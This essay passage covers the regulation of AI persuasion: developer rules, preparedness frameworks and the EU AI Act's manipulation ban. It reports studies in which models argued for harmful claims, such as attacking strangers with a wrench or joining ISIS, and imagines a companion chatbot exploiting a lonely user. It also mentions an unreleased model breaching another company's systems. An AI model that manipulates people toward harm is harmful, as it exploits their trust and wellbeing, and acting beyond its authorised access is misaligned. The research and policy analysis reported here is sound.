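A regulator could also, in theory, require chatbots to write short, slow replies on political questions, because AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers held it to human length and speed. Nobody has tried this as policy, and chatbots would still be persuasive, since the limited AI matched the debaters. The experiment also doesn't show whether a regulator should shorten replies or slow them down.

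Limiting the length and speed of answers would take away much of what makes the models useful. Someone who asks how a ballot measure would affect her pension needs a few paragraphs, and a 55-word reply after a minute and a half would serve her badly. The limit also wouldn't affect poems, which are already short.

### What developers forbid

Companies that build AI models publish rules for how the models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets businesses limit what Claude does for their customers, but not use Claude against them. Whatever a business instructs, Claude should by default never psychologically manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. It should also never lead people to believe that they are talking to a human. If it worked, the rule against manipulation would protect a nurse from such pressure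 when she asks her employer's assistant about extra shifts.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) prohibits content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. ChatGPT may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but it should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It should even decline to tailor political arguments to a user who describes himself and asks it to change his mind, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to influence. A separate policy bans using OpenAI's products for campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale.

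Distinguishing targeted from general persuasion makes ethical sense, since exploiting a particular person's insecurities is close to the definition of manipulation. But the distinction is a poor guide to how much a text will influence readers. In the *Science* experiments, tailoring messages to the reader increased persuasion far less than instructing the model to use facts, so the Model Spec permits the more effective method and restricts the less effective one. The restriction on targeting also covers only political views. A poem meant to get a lonely widow's savings falls under OpenAI's other rules, such as those on illicit behaviour.

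Models do not always follow these rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against published rules. GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent on average for following OpenAI's rules, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with 84 per cent on the rules of its developer, Anthropic.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, tested how readily models agree to persuade people towards harm. They told one model to persuade a user of some claim. A second model played the user, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The 600 topics ranged from the claim that cake is better than pie to the claim that the user should abduct people for ransom.

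All the models argued for the harmless claims, and many also argued for the harmful ones when the researchers simply asked. GPT-4o refused on only 10 to 40 per cent of the clearly harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade in about 30 per cent of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o mini tried to convince the simulated user to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining ISIS.

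These results show whether models will write persuasive messages, but not how dangerous the messages are, since no people read them. Kowal and colleagues chose this measure deliberately. It would be unethical to test on people whether a model can recruit them into terrorism, and a recruiter who fails with 999 readers out of 1,000 can still do serious harm. The results do show that developers had not blocked the most obvious route to such harm, though they can largely do so. After Kowal and colleagues reported their findings to Google, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less likely to argue for extreme topics.

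Refusals protect readers better against texts that advocate harm than against ordinary texts put to harmful use. A model can recognise a request for an ISIS pamphlet, but it can't tell whether a poem about a flooded village is for a real charity or an invented one unless the person asking reveals it. Persuaders can also run a model on their own computers, where no company's policy on campaigning applies.

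### Thresholds for dangerous persuasion

The largest developers also publish frameworks that name the abilities they consider most dangerous and commit the company to precautions when a model acquires them. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons such as biological ones, and models' ability to act on their own. OpenAI promised not to release any model it rated above medium risk.

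In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the framework would now track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations into misuse. It didn't explain in the announcement which of the criteria persuasion failed to meet. Persuasion most likely failed the last one, because propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it.

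*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called downgrading persuasion a mistake given models' growing persuasive power. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states than to the average user. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks just as their models approached them. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was not even among the framework's research categories, which cover risks OpenAI wants to understand better.

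One researcher outside OpenAI, who asked Fortune not to name him, defended the change. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion because it is vaguer than the risk of a chemical attack and hard to test before release. He was right about the vagueness, but later experiments have partly answered his point about testing. Researchers can measure how much a model sways study volunteers, though not how much it would sway a whole country.

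Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Further training made the small Llama model about 50% more persuasive, so testing only the original model could miss much of how persuasive a determined user could make it.

Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite five months later, adding harmful manipulation to its own framework. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over its interactions with people, where severe harm can reasonably be expected. A model that reaches this threshold needs a written safety case, and the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public.

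In the April 2026 revision, Google also introduced lower, early thresholds for weapons and for models that might escape human control, but none for manipulation. It still marks the manipulation threshold as exploratory. For models that reach that threshold, it recommends only moderate protection against theft, partly because harm from manipulation would build up slowly and society could defend itself. That reasoning relies on defences such as warnings and inoculation being in place when people need them. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk objected more generally that the framework depends on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability.

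Google tests for the threshold with experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) concludes from them that success in one field, such as finance, does not predict success in another, such as health. A low score on one topic is therefore little reassurance about the others. She adds that Google is looking for an ethical way to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, which would be much closer to testing whether AI can move people to act against their values than anything it has published.

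OpenAI has since addressed persuasion again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, among the systemic risks. It has severity tiers, or at least draft tiers, for the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better remedy than testing before it. Monitoring can catch a network of fake accounts that all use ChatGPT, but it is less likely to catch one man using it to write tender messages to one woman, and it doesn't cover other companies' models.

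In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), this followed an unreleased model's breach of another company's systems and a finding that an upcoming model might have reached the critical cybersecurity threshold. The reported changes concern monitoring, security and training, with no sign yet that persuasion will return to the framework.

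Ana's loss of 900 euros is too small to be covered by any of these documents. OpenAI's compliance framework, for example, is concerned with harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. These thresholds are meant for catastrophes, so someone who loses her rent because of a poem has to rely on the ordinary rules for models and on the law.

### The European ban

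Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft, but the final text, which has applied since February 2025, keeps the same main conditions. The system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, the person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. National authorities enforce the ban, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

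Suppose a registered charity uses a model to write a poem about a real flood and prints "An AI wrote this poem to persuade you to give" under the title. Ana reads the poem, cries and gives the 900 euros.

The technique is hard to call subliminal, since the reader reads every word. But the students in the first rhyme experiment did not realise that rhyme affected their ratings, so a poem may well influence readers partly without their knowledge. If that were enough to make a text subliminal, every rhymed slogan written by a model would count.

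Whether the poem is manipulative depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers dispute. El-Sayed and colleagues cite an influential definition that requires manipulation to be covert, so a poem that announces its purpose would not be manipulative. They also cite Michael Klenk, who argues that this requirement has counterexamples. He seems right, at least in some cases, because a person can know that a friend is playing on her guilt and still give in.

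The next condition is impairment. Ana had accurate information about the flood and the fund, and a feeling that fits the facts can improve a decision. She forgot the rent, but people forget things while reading all kinds of texts. A court would need to decide whether the poem impaired her judgment or only occupied her attention, without seeing into her mind.

Causation is no easier to establish. If 12 per cent of the poem's readers donate and 9 per cent of a comparison group do, the poem accounts for a quarter of the donors among its readers, but nobody can tell whether Ana donated because of it.

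The harm is the clearest element in Ana's case and also the strangest, because it depends on the reader. A wealthy neighbour could read the same poem, give the same sum and suffer no harm. The ban therefore can't classify a poem as lawful or unlawful by its words. Ana's case would almost certainly fail, and the European Commission's guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

Small changes to the story make the law much easier to apply. If the flood never happened, the poem is deceptive, though ordinary fraud law already covers that. If a companion chatbot has learned that Ana spends freely when she is lonely, and sends her the poem at two in the morning on the anniversary of her father's death, the technique, the impairment and the likely harm are all plainer. The system's conduct makes the difference, even if the poem is word for word the same, and a regulator can examine that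 conduct through the system's instructions and records.

### What a stricter ban would cost

A rule restricting all AI-written emotional appeals would avoid the difficult conditions, but it would also restrict a hospice that uses a model to help write a memorial verse, and a campaigner with little money and poor English who wants people to care about a polluted river. Wealthier organisations could hire human writers and carry on as before. Plato took roughly this approach when he shut most poetry out of his ideal city. The rule would also have treated the fictional silent town in *Silent Spring* as suspect if Rachel Carson had used a model to draft it.

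Screening texts for manipulation would make many mistakes even with good software. Suppose that one poem in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a program correctly classifies 95 per cent of manipulative poems and 95 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 poems, it would catch 95 of the 100 manipulative ones and wrongly flag 4,995 honest ones, or about 53 for each manipulative poem it caught. Actual programs, including the one that Akbulut and colleagues used, do much worse on hard cases.

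Persuasion also does a lot of good. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people pay for it in coaching, weight management and learning new skills, and conversations with models have weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Even a general warning could reduce these benefits. If it halves the effect of a model that argues for a conspiracy theory, it might also halve the effect of one that argues against it. Orchinik and Rand recognise this problem and call for research on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical of everything. They tested only political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so the effect of their warning on helpful persuasion is still unknown.

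The best argument for heavier restriction applies to AI systems that talk to the same people every day, because those conversations are private and no one else is there to object. Rules for these systems could ban hidden sponsors and require companies to let outside researchers study their records, and regulators would not have to judge individual poems.
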